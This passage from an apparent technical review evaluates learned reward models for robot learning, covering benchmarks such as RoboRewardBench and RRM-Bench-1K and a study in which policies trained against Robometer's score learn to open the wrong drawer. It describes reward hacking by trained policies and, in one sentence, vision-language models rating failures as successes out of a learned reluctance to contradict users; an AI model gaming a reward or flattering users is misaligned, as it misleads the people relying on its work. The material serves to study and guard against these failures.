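Ranking by the sum is a fair test if an engineer plans to use the level of progress as the reward at each step, because training then maximises the same sum. It is a poor test if the reward is the change in progress or the final score.

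### Whether cameras show enough

Tian and colleagues attribute the models' over-rewarding to a lack of examples of failure. One objection is that the models lack information instead. Cameras do not record force, touch, sound or temperature, and a person might need some of these to judge how well a robot handled an object. Tian and colleagues accept this limit but reply that people judged the rollouts accurately without force or touch readings, so missing signals cannot fully explain why the models over-reward.

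The reply is weaker than it looks, because RoboArena's evaluators ran the robots in person. They could hear a collision or look at the scene from another angle, but a model that receives only camera images can't. A fairer comparison would have people judge the same images as the model. The lid and nuts examples come closer to this, since both mistakes are visible in the video frames.

The objection still holds for things that cameras barely show, such as grip firmness in RynnValue's data-filtering test. More failure videos would not supply that information.

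### Mistakes about whether the task is done

Some errors are more basic than missing a rough movement. Lee and colleagues examined rollouts that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had scored from 1 to 5 on their real arm. They give three examples:

| Instruction | What the robot did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the drawer out | Missed the handle; the drawer stayed closed | 5 |
| Pull the drawer out | Opened the drawer | 2 |
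| Move the toy monkey onto the towel | Held the monkey above the towel | 5 |

Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe each video in detail. It identified the objects correctly but got the decisive moments wrong. For the closed drawer, it described fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling. For the opened drawer, its description ended with the gripper about to take hold. For the monkey, it described a placement that the video does not clearly show. Lee and colleagues suggest that, for the closed drawer, the model filled in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence.

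General-purpose models make a similar mistake. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to reward the robot for unfolding the shirt. The model wrote a program that scored how much the image changed between frames, so any movement earned a reward. The researchers found that vision-language models usually give reasonable scores to expert demonstrations paired with the correct instruction, but often rate failed attempts as successful. They attribute this to training on human feedback, which makes models less likely to contradict what a user appears to believe.

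Training on robot data does not remove such errors. In one test, a robot had to press the enter key on a keyboard, and only a small change on the screen showed whether it had succeeded. Robometer gave almost the same reward to a success and a similar-looking failure, and RoboReward scored the failure as a success. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that was supposed to put an onion in a pot but put an egg on the pot instead. The correct grade was 1, but RoboReward 8B gave the attempt a 5.

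In all these cases, the models failed to do what progress and end-state rewards are meant to do, so a better definition of execution quality would not have corrected these failures.

### RoboRewardBench

To measure how common such errors are, Lee and colleagues built RoboRewardBench, a test set of 2,831 real robot videos from 14 types of robot. A model takes a video and its instruction as input and predicts a grade from 1 to 5 using RoboReward's rubric. The benchmark measures the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted and correct grades. If a model predicts 4, 2 and 5 where the correct grades are 5, 2 and 3, its error is (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1.

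About a third of the videos (1,000) come from RoboArena and include natural failures. The rest come from successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues obtained lower grades from these by cutting videos short or pairing them with instructions the robot had not carried out. A person then checked every example against the video, and the researchers discarded those whose grade did not match.

They tested 22 models. Some of the results are below, with two later ones from Leng, Man and colleagues (2026), in *FLORA*, who built the reward model Flora-Rewarder at NVIDIA:

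| Model | Mean error in grades |
|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.400 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 |

If all five grades were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. Four of the 22 models had a larger error.

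A model's average error can differ greatly from its error on a particular dataset. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos but 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot handling towels. On a set of table-setting and coffee-making tasks, its error was 1.20, while Gemini 3 Flash, which ranked 12th overall, had an error of 0.10. An engineer choosing a reward model should therefore test it on videos of the robot and task it will be used for.

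Small differences in the ranking deserve little weight. GPT-5 mini helped to produce and check the altered examples, and the human checkers saw its reasoning beside each video, which may have improved its result. On the RoboArena videos, GPT-5 mini fell further behind RoboReward 8B (0.862 against 0.768). The testing procedure matters even more. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) lists RoboReward 8B with an error of 1.11 on the same benchmark, far above the 0.665 its developers report. Leng and colleagues took the 0.665 from the original publication, so the gap between it and their own 0.400 is also uncertain.

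Like the rubric, the benchmark covers only the final state, so it does not test whether a model notices rough handling along the way.

### Newer models and execution quality

The models that Tian and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and ranking has improved considerably since. Leng and colleagues tested how well models rank rollouts by quality, using 567 rollouts from a benchmark released with Robometer. They report Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. GPT-6 Astra reached 0.82, while the published figure for Robo-Dopamine is 0.45. If there are no ties, these correspond to about 91% and 73% of pairs in the right order. The rollouts differ from those in the RoboArena study, so GPT-6 Astra's performance on tool use there is unknown. In a test of 27 reward models, Liang and colleagues likewise found that the best final scores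 now rank whole rollouts well enough for selecting and filtering data.

Judging execution quality moment by moment remains much harder. Leng and colleagues had people label each half-second step of 40 rollouts of two-armed robots as normal, suboptimal or failure. A step counted as a failure if it ruined the task, made it impossible to complete, or caused something unsafe or destructive. A later recovery did not improve an earlier step's label. The researchers then asked models to assign the same labels.

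GPT-6 Astra identified none of the failure steps, and no other general-purpose model found more than 11.7% of them. Astra's main weakness was in judging how serious a mistake was. It separated bad steps of either kind from normal ones almost as well as Flora-Rewarder did, and in one video it correctly described a falling part but did not label the fall a failure.

Leng and colleagues trained Flora-Rewarder on human labels of this kind. In their own internal test, it found 53.3% of the failure steps but also labelled about 11% of normal steps as failures. If one step in 20 were a failure and the rest were normal, only about one in five of its failure labels would be correct.

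## Testing whether the score falls when the task goes wrong

A reward given at every step should fall when the robot loses something it has achieved, for example by knocking over an object it has just placed. VOC, the usual check on progress scores, is a poor test of this because it uses successful videos, in which such setbacks are rare. In November 2026, Liang and colleagues released RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark focused on these setbacks, as part of their survey. None of the 27 models they tested detected the setbacks reliably, although several were good at picking the best of a set of finished rollouts.

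### Why a clock passes the usual test

VOC measures only how well scores follow time order, so a clock that outputs the fraction of time elapsed, without using the video, gets a perfect 1. Liang and colleagues included such a clock as a control, and it scored higher on VOC than every model they tested.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that VOC can also penalise a correct score if the robot makes a mistake on the way to success. Suppose a robot drops an object and picks it up again, and its true progress at five moments is 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.6 and 1. A model that outputs exactly these values has a rank correlation with time of only 0.7, while the clock still gets 1.

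In longer videos, setbacks may hardly affect the correlation. *UR-VC* (2026) corrects time labels for cloth handling so that they can fall, for instance when a grasp slips and the wrinkles return. The corrected score was about to fall at 13.4% of frames, yet its overall correlation with time was 0.98. A score can therefore have a VOC close to 1 whether it responds to setbacks or ignores them.

*RoboValue* uses a harder test called Cycle-VOC, which plays a successful video forwards and then backwards. The score should rise in the first half and fall in the second, and the result is the average agreement with this pattern over both halves. A score that only tracks elapsed time gets 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, so its average is 0. The 32-billion-parameter version of TOPReward has a VOC of 0.94 but a Cycle-VOC of 0.25. If its forward half matches its VOC, its result for the backward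 half is about −0.43, so the score tended to rise while the video played backwards. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, gets 0.99 on VOC and 0.96 on Cycle-VOC.

Backward videos are still a poor substitute for real failures. A video of a cup being dropped looks different from a reversed video of someone lifting one. Some models, including Robometer, were also trained on rewound videos. Robometer scores 0.89 on Cycle-VOC but detected only 26% of the falls in RRM-Bench-1K.

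### Labels that fall when the robot loses ground

RRM-Bench-1K contains 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies, covering 52 tasks and five types of robot. None of the failures were staged. Many of the videos are the same rollout filmed from another camera, or part of a rollout judged against a narrower instruction. The published counts imply fewer than 220 separate rollouts.

For each task, the researchers list the units that earn credit, such as each object that must reach a certain place, and what makes a unit lose that credit. Annotators then go through each rollout frame by frame and mark completions, failed attempts and losses. A program turns these marks into a progress label for every moment. In one rollout, a robot putting books back completes two of four units, but the label drops to 0 when it sweeps the shelf off the table after 19.6 seconds.

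These labels depend on the state of the task, so careless handling affects them only if it changes that state. For example, the blow to the shelf in the bowl demonstration would not lower them. The other benchmarks in this section also mainly measure whether the task advances, so they provide little evidence about gentleness or safety.

### Four situations that separate progress from its appearance

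Liang and colleagues group the difficult rollouts into four suites. In each, a robot can appear to make progress without doing so, or make progress that the camera does not show. They also plot nine models' scores on individual rollouts. These plots illustrate the models' errors but do not show how common they are.

A robot makes a watering motion with a can, but the plant gets no water, and the can later tips over. Six of the nine models, including Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Opus 5.5, kept or raised their scores after the failed watering.

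In one example of a broken constraint, a robot picks up a product, carries it and releases it into the wrong basket. Each movement succeeds, but the progress label returns to 0 because the instruction named another basket. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full progress. Only the score from VLAC-Cut, a robot reward model trained on recordings with failures and recoveries, ended near zero.

When the shelf of books fell, undoing what had been achieved, the scores from five of the nine models dropped to 0.05 or below. Flora-Rewarder's score stayed near 0.5. VLAC-Cut's score ended higher than before the fall, although it had judged the wrong-basket case correctly.

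A robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. The front camera shows every step, but the wrist camera faces the drawer front and misses the placement. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera. The low score is cautious, but it can't be distinguished from a score for failure. Ideally, the model's output would indicate that the task can't be judged from this view.

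### Precision, recall and F1

Liang and colleagues measure how often the models make such errors by comparing moments one second apart. If the label rises or falls between them, the model's score should move in the same direction. A score that stays the same counts as a miss.

Suppose the label rises in 90 of these one-second steps and falls in 10. A model's score falls in 8 steps, and 4 of them are real falls. Then

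- precision, the share of predicted falls that are real, is 4/8 = 0.5;
- recall, the share of real falls that the model detects, is 4/10 = 0.4;
- F1, which combines the two, is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.44.

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A clock predicts a rise every time, so it is right in 90 of the 100 steps, but its recall and F1 for falls are 0. RRM-Bench-1K has almost the same proportion of falls, with 1,702 in 17,381 steps. Overall accuracy is therefore misleading, and results for falls need to be reported separately.

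### How often the models detect a fall

The table shows results with a single camera. The VOC column is for successful rollouts, and the other columns are for falls.

| Model | VOC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 |
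| RynnValue 4B | 0.459 | 0.153 | 0.507 | 0.235 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| TOPReward (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 0.379 | 0.111 | 0.503 | 0.182 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.807 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |
| Clock | 1.000 | – | 0 | 0 |

GPT-6.1 Sol had the best F1, at 0.366. Most of the falls in its score were real, but it missed three quarters of the real falls. Most of the specialised robot models instead show too many falls, because their scores fluctuate. For the median specialised model, the score fell in 25% of the steps in which the label rose. In 1,000 steps with about 900 rises and 100 falls, that would be about 225 false falls, more than twice the number of real ones. RoboReward, whose score has only five levels, gave the same score before and after 73% of the steps and detected 4% of the falls.

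The results also depend on how the question is asked. Liang and colleagues gave the general-purpose models in the table the whole video and asked for a completion percentage for every frame. They also showed the models two images one second apart and asked whether the later one was closer to the goal or further from it. With image pairs, recall rose and precision fell for all seven general-purpose models. GPT-6.1 Sol's recall rose from 0.244 to 0.355, and its precision fell from 0.736 to 0.326. An engineer can therefore reduce missed falls by accepting more false alarms.

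The recall figures may somewhat understate how well the models do. About half of the falls mark the end of a failed attempt, during which the labelled score rises temporarily. A model that never raised its score for the attempt has no increase to reverse, but it is counted as missing both the rise and the fall. This problem doesn't affect the 704 falls that follow a drop or a failed release, and the general-purpose models detected only 12% to 39% of those when given whole videos.

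Some models were better at detecting the loss of a completed condition, such as the fallen shelf. Robometer detected 55% of these losses and the 8-billion-parameter Robo-Dopamine 2.0 detected 68%, while RoboReward detected none. All 66 losses come from seven rollouts, so the percentages could change a lot with more data.

### Wrong placements look like progress

Models missed wrong placements more often than drops. In 54 steps, the label fell because the robot had put an object in the wrong place. The general-purpose models detected at most 6% of these falls with whole videos and between 4% and 35% with image pairs. The image-pair results were hardly better than chance, because a model whose score falls in 30% of all steps would detect about 30% of any type of fall by chance, and no general-purpose model exceeded its own chance rate by more than 4 percentage points. Robometer exceeded its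 chance rate by 19 points, but no specialised model detected more than half of the wrong placements.

Liang and colleagues explain that dropping an object looks like a setback, but putting it in the wrong place looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction. *RoboValue* provides separate evidence for this explanation. It pairs each successful video with the true instruction and four altered ones, which change the object, action, placement or constraint. The score should rise most under the true instruction. Flora-Rewarder ranked the true instruction above all four altered ones in 70% of videos, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 47%.

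The Robo-Dopamine models did this in less than 4% of videos. More than half the time, changing the instruction did not change their scores at all. The models had also received a demonstration of the task, and their scores seem to have depended on that demonstration instead of the instruction. An engineer who reuses such a model for a new instruction in the same scene may therefore reward the old task.

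### When the camera does not show the result

About a third of the videos in RRM-Bench-1K show only part of what a model needs to judge the task. Liang and colleagues compared these videos with clearer views of the same rollouts and found that 24 of 26 models were worse at telling rises from falls with the poorer view.

Another test used 22 videos that show nothing relevant to the task. When given image pairs, six of the seven general-purpose models still scored 55% to 99% of the steps as progress. When given whole videos, the general-purpose models gave nearly constant scores, which is more sensible but counts as an error in the direction test.

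None of the tested interfaces has an output for views that show too little to judge progress. For the general-purpose models, this was partly because of the prompts chosen for the test. The prompt for image pairs allowed only "closer" or "further", and the prompt for whole videos required a number for every frame. The results do not show how well these models would identify useless views if the prompt allowed that answer. Specialised models that can only output a number would need an additional output to flag such views.

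Extra cameras help some models. On 205 rollouts and parts of rollouts filmed by three cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for falls, using image pairs, rose from 0.348 with one view to 0.514 with all three. Robo-Dopamine, which has separate inputs for three cameras, did better with a poor main view and two other views than with a good main view alone. Part of this gain may be artificial, because the single-camera test fed the same image to all three inputs. The result also depended on which camera was the main one, so reordering the cameras can change the reward.

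### Tests built around errors and recovery

Successful demonstrations often contain small mistakes that the operator corrects. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) marked the moments when these corrections began in four real tasks. The score should be lower at that moment than before the mistake or after the recovery.

| Model | VOC | Higher before the mistake | Higher after the recovery |
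|---|---|---|---|
| Clock (by calculation) | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 8.6% | 82.8% |
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 32.9% | 91.7% |
| ReTVL, their own model | 0.987 | 74.0% | 96.7% |

Robometer's results are close to those of a clock. ReTVL had the advantage of training on marked corrections in the same four tasks. But its only inputs are the video and the instruction, so its result shows that the images contained enough information to detect most of these mistakes. The two models' VOC scores differ little.

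*RoboValue* also tests how a model's score changes after the robot makes an error. A person steers the robot into the same kind of mistake several times. The robot then carries on without correcting it, recovers, or tries to recover and fails. A model passes only if its score moves in the right direction at every stage. If the directions were random, it would pass about 17% of the time. The highest pass rate was 34% for models without a demonstration of the task and 39% for models with one. Several models' scores rose during a recovery attempt but did not fall when it failed. The test is strict, and it is debatable whether the score should have to rise during an attempt that later fails. Under this requirement, a model whose score rises only once a recovery has succeeded does not pass.

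Wang and colleagues report more encouraging figures. Their dataset, ReSTEP, contains 3,156 real rollouts of parcel handling and medicine-bottle scanning, including 263 with mistakes that annotators marked frame by frame. They trained their own model and SARM on labels that fall during mistakes. On bottle scanning, their model had a mean error of 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, and SARM had 0.035. But mistakes take up only about 3% of the annotated frames in that task, so a low mean error could hide large errors on those frames. A model that was wrong by 0.3 on all of them and right everywhere else would have a mean error of 0.009. Every rollout ends in success, so the dataset cannot show whether a score stays low after a final failure.

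A test can also prevent a model that only tracks elapsed time from scoring well by including as many setbacks as advances. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) does this with 1,800 pairs of moments, so a model that always predicts progress is right only half the time. Results on balanced data can still overstate performance on a robot. Suppose a model judges 80% of advances and 80% of setbacks correctly. If one step in ten is a setback, then in 100 steps it detects 8 setbacks and raises 18 false alarms, so its precision in detecting setbacks is only 0.31.

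Errors in the score also affect evaluations that rely on it. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses Robo-Dopamine's progress curves to grade robot policies, partly by how much of the progress lost in their largest setback they regain. On real robots, the policy π0.5 recovered 100% by this measure but completed only 17% of its tasks. Persistent retrying could explain this, but so could a fluctuating score, because a false fall followed by a return to the previous level looks like a recovery.

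### Scenes that look like an earlier stage

A score can also fall when the robot has lost no progress, because the scene looks like an earlier stage of the task. In *RoboValue*'s test of successful rollouts with repeated actions and recurring scenes, RynnValue's scores had a correlation of about −0.24 with time, while GPT-6.1 Sol's reached 0.90. TOPReward's 32-billion-parameter version reached 0.91, but a score that only tracked elapsed time would also do well here, and TOPReward had failed the test with backward videos. The two tests are therefore more informative together.

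*ProgressCompass* (2026) describes a similar problem with repeated actions. If a robot has to press a button eight times, the frames look almost the same each time, and a model may give all eight presses the same score. Giving five progress models the current position in the task reduced their errors by about four fifths. An engineer whose robot already follows a list of steps could supply this information easily, provided the system correctly identifies which step the robot has reached.

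### Choosing finished rollouts and rewarding each step

Final scores were much more reliable than changes in the score from one second to the next. RRM-Bench-1K has 28 tasks in which some rollouts got further than others. The rollout to which GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest final score was the most complete in 85% of these tasks, compared with 75% for Flora-Rewarder and 44% for a random choice. RoboReward had detected only 4% of the falls, but when Liang and colleagues kept the 10% of rollouts it scored highest, 93% were fully complete, compared with 47% in a random selection.

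Detecting falls does not guarantee accurate final scores either. VLAC-Cut had the best F1 for falls among the specialised single-camera models, but it gave half of 34 failed rollouts with ineffective motion or broken constraints a final score typical of success. Flora-Rewarder did so for 3%.

A score good enough to choose among finished rollouts may therefore be unfit to reward each step. When each change in the score is a reward, a score that falls by mistake penalises a useful action, and one that fails to fall after a setback lets the robot keep credit for progress it has lost. Liang and colleagues conclude that none of the models they tested is ready to reward every step or to monitor a robot as it works.

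Before using a score to choose rollouts, an engineer should check how often it picks the best one on the intended tasks. Before using it at every step, they should also count how often it fails to fall when it should and how often it falls when it shouldn't, separately for drops, wrong placements and lost achievements, and compare the results with those of a score based only on elapsed time. A score that passes only the first check can still provide a single reward at the end of each rollout. Lee and colleagues used RoboReward this way to train a real robot arm, so its poor performance on the second check does not contradict their results.

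## What training against the score does to a policy

Training a robot with a reward model that scores most rollouts correctly can still make one kind of mistake more frequent. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's score as the reward. Training made the policy more likely to open the middle drawer, but also more likely to open the upper drawer by mistake. They call this a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name and fails the requested task.

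### Opening the wrong drawer

The experiment used a simulated arm and a diffusion policy, which produces a short sequence of actions by refining random numbers in several steps. The upper drawer started partly open. A rollout succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It was a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer fell short of that and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. In 512 test rollouts, the starting policy had 88 successes (17.2%), 72 wrong-object failures (14.1%) and 352 other failures, most of which made little progress.

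Luo and colleagues then trained this policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 40 rounds of 126 rollouts. Robometer received eight frames of each rollout, and the only reward was its estimated probability of success at the last frame. In the control runs, the reward was how far the middle drawer was actually open at the end, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. The changes below are in percentage points.

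| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures increased in every run with a learned reward. In the control runs they changed by 1.6 points, with a margin of error of 3.6 points, so the true change may be zero. The task, starting policy and algorithm were the same throughout, which leaves the reward as the cause of the difference. The learned rewards gave credit for the wrong drawer. Partial credit alone does not explain the failures, because the control reward also gave partial credit for a half-open drawer.

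The wrong-object count leaves out rollouts in which the robot opened both drawers, because those count as successes. Luo and colleagues later ran three more training runs with Robometer and three more with the true reward. Over all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, of which 5.1 came from rollouts that also opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm. With the true reward, success rose by 14.5 points, of which 3.7 came from such rollouts. The true reward does not discourage this side effect either, because it measures only the middle drawer.

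The researchers also ran some of the trained policies on a real Franka arm, with a cabinet that matched the simulated one and no further training. In 120 trials per condition, the starting policy had wrong-object failures in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer-trained policies in 24.2%, and the policies trained on the true opening in 10.0%. The 14.2-point difference between the two trained groups has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so training with Robometer probably does lead to more of these failures, but how many more is uncertain. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

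### Why the usual checks miss it

Before trusting a reward model, engineers usually check that it separates successes from failures and that the policy's success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks on the drawer task.

AUROC, a common measure of separation, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's rollouts, but only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

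The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average. Wrong-object failures were 17% of all failures, and against the other 83% Robometer's AUROC was 0.914:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. In a second study, with a different starting policy and drawer layout, Robometer usually scored wrong-object failures above successes (an AUROC of 0.372), yet its overall AUROC was 0.813.

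Luo and colleagues tested whether Robometer's score depended on which drawer the instruction named by rescoring stored rollouts with only the instruction changed. With an instruction to pick up a cup, the average scores fell below 0.02. With an instruction to open the top drawer, rollouts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75 and those that had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. The score therefore reflected the type of task but not whether the robot had opened the right drawer. RoboReward 8B had the same fault.

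To train Robometer, Liang and colleagues paired some videos with instructions from other videos and set the progress target for those pairs to 0. But a network can reject many of these pairs from the type of task alone, which may be why Robometer did not learn to tell one drawer from another.

Training raised the success rate by turning other failures into successes, but it also turned some of them into wrong-object failures. In the second study, Luo and colleagues tested five Robometer-trained policies from the same 512 starting conditions as the original policy. Across the five, 302 rollouts changed from other failures to successes and 189 to wrong-object failures. Only 45 changed from success to wrong-object failure, and 50 changed the other way. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have seen the improvement but missed the shift from other failures to wrong-object failures.

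### How training reweights rollouts

A simple model of training explains why both outcomes can grow. Many training methods raise the policy's average score while limiting how far it moves from the starting policy. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if both policies produce every rollout equally often and grows as they differ. Training then maximises

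E_π[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E_π[r] is the average score of rollouts from the new policy π, π₀ is the starting policy, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The policy that maximises this is

π*(τ) = π₀(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where τ is a rollout, r(τ) is its score, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each rollout by a factor that grows with its score.

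To prove this, solve the formula for the score:

r(τ) = β·log(π*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β·log Z

The KL divergence from π₀ is the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over the new policy's rollouts. Substituting both into the quantity to be maximised gives

E_π[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is 0 only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. ∎

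The same rule applies to a class of rollouts, such as all wrong-object failures. Its share is multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) within the class and divided by the average over all rollouts. When β is large, training is weak and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the share is multiplied by about

1 + (mean score of the class − mean score of all rollouts)/β

Under weak training, a class therefore becomes more common exactly when its mean score is above the overall mean, even if successes score higher. On the drawer task, the overall mean was 0.32, and wrong-object failures averaged 0.61.

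The table works through the drawer case with 1/β = 2, using Robometer's mean scores on the starting policy's rollouts.

| | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.7% |
| Mean score | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| exp(2 × score) | 3.60 | 3.39 | 1.43 |
| Share × factor | 0.619 | 0.478 | 0.985 |
| New share | 30% | 23% | 47% |

The new shares are the products in the fourth row divided by their sum, 2.08. This calculation gives every rollout in a class the same score, although real scores vary. If wrong-object failures had also scored 0.18, their share would have fallen to 11% and successes would have risen to 34%.

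With stronger training, small differences near the top of the scale matter more. In the simplified example, the share of wrong-object failures is 37% at 1/β = 10 and falls to 31% at 1/β = 20, because successes score slightly higher. With real scores, what strong training produces depends on which rollouts score highest. In the second drawer study, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts were wrong-object failures.

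Luo and colleagues saw the effect of training against the score in a restricted experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed random inputs to an otherwise frozen policy. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, and successes fell from 12 to 4. In a second run with the same algorithm, wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53 and successes fell from 10 to 4. Robometer's average score more than doubled in both runs, though the success rate would have revealed the problem.

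The formula predicts the direction of change better than its size, because full training can also produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed. Luo and colleagues applied it to the actual scores and chose β to match the rise in score after training. For Robometer on the drawer task, it predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 points in success and 10.2 in wrong-object failures. For another reward, a success classifier trained on simulator labels, it predicted a 33-point gain in success, about twice the measured 16.

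Stopping training earlier reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. In the second study, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7 points after 10 rounds. After 40 rounds, the increases were 8.4 and 3.8 points.

### When two outcomes compete directly

On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other rollout, and most of the others scored low. Luo and colleagues also studied a task that was mainly a choice between two objects. A simulated arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube (the decoy) nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by position, and swapping the cubes largely reversed which one it stacked.

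A wrong stack therefore replaced a correct one. Here, the rule compares the score of wrong stacks with that of correct stacks rather than with the overall mean. Robometer tended to score a stack higher if the cube came from the second of the two positions. Luo and colleagues used this tendency to predict the result of training for three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Mean score, correct stacks | Mean score, wrong stacks | Prediction for wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before and after training |
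|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube first, near-red decoy second | 0.55 | 0.67 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, red cube second | 0.73 | 0.52 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Red cube first, near-red or blue decoy second | 0.67 | about 0.45 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. The third arrangement avoided the problem because stacks of the blue decoy scored below 0.2. The policy learned a single position preference for both decoy colours, and the red cube's position scored better on average. Success reached 88% in the second arrangement and 84% in the third.

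In the first arrangement, the success rate would probably have revealed the problem. Three control runs that scored the same final scenes from newly rendered images ended with 1, 1 and 29 successes out of 128, compared with 24 before training. The drawer task is more worrying in this respect because its success rate rose.

### A check to run before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's rollouts and their scores, so engineers can apply it before training. Luo and colleagues propose four steps:

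1. Run the starting policy once on the planned evaluation.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the candidate reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the rollouts they compete with.

The check took 120 to 512 rollouts in the studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can supply the labels, or a person can label videos from a real robot. In the 120 real trials of the starting drawer policy, wrong-object failures had an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all trials, so the check gives the same warning with real images.

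Its predictions were right in all nine studies. It flagged the reward in five, and in each the learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than the true reward. In the other four, two of which used a modified Robometer reward, the learned reward produced no more of these failures than the true reward. Luo and colleagues made seven of the nine predictions before training.

This is a good record, but it comes from one team and two tasks, and step 4 requires judgement. If the team had compared wrong stacks with all rollouts, whose mean score was between 0.30 and 0.34, the check would have flagged all three stacking arrangements and been wrong about two. If they had compared wrong-object failures with successes on the drawer task, the check would have missed the Robometer case, where the means were 0.61 and 0.64. An engineer therefore has to work out in advance whether the policy is choosing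 between two objects or mostly failing with both.

The check also covers only failures that someone has thought to label. An engineer could label rough handling in the same way. Suppose 10% of a policy's rollouts are careful successes, 10% are rough successes and 80% are failures. If both kinds of success score 0.9, failures score 0.2 and 1/β = 2, each kind of success grows to about 25% of rollouts. Rough handling becomes more common even though it scores no higher than careful handling. A reward for true success would have the same effect, because it would also be equal for both. Luo and colleagues did not test rough handling, but the rollouts that opened both drawers became more common under both the learned and the true reward.

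### When accuracy does predict success

Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained with it, which suggests that more accurate reward models train better policies. They measured this using versions of one reward model from different stages of its training, along with the base model they started from.

This is compatible with the drawer results because Lee and colleagues measured only success. A reward can raise both success and wrong-object failures, and Lee and colleagues' correlation would not show the rise in those failures. None of the three Robomimic tasks they used is designed to test a choice between similar objects.

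They also compared versions of a single model. As a model trains, many of its errors tend to shrink together, so its average error is a reasonable guide to its overall quality. But two different models can have the same average error yet make different mistakes.

An average can also hide a serious but uncommon error. Suppose a five-level scorer grades the drawer rollouts perfectly, except that it gives every wrong-object failure a 5 when the correct grade is 1. These failures make up 14.1% of the rollouts, so its mean error is 0.141 × 4 = 0.56, lower than the 0.665 Lee and colleagues report for RoboReward 8B on their own benchmark. Yet this scorer gives wrong-object failures the same score as successes, so under the reweighting rule, training would multiply both by the same factor.

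Research on language models suggests that accuracy is a weaker guide when the reward models differ more. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. A reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it scored the preferred answer highest, was a poor guide to how much the language models improved. Ignoring some harmless errors usually improved the prediction, but the correlation was still below 0.4.

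### High rewards without success

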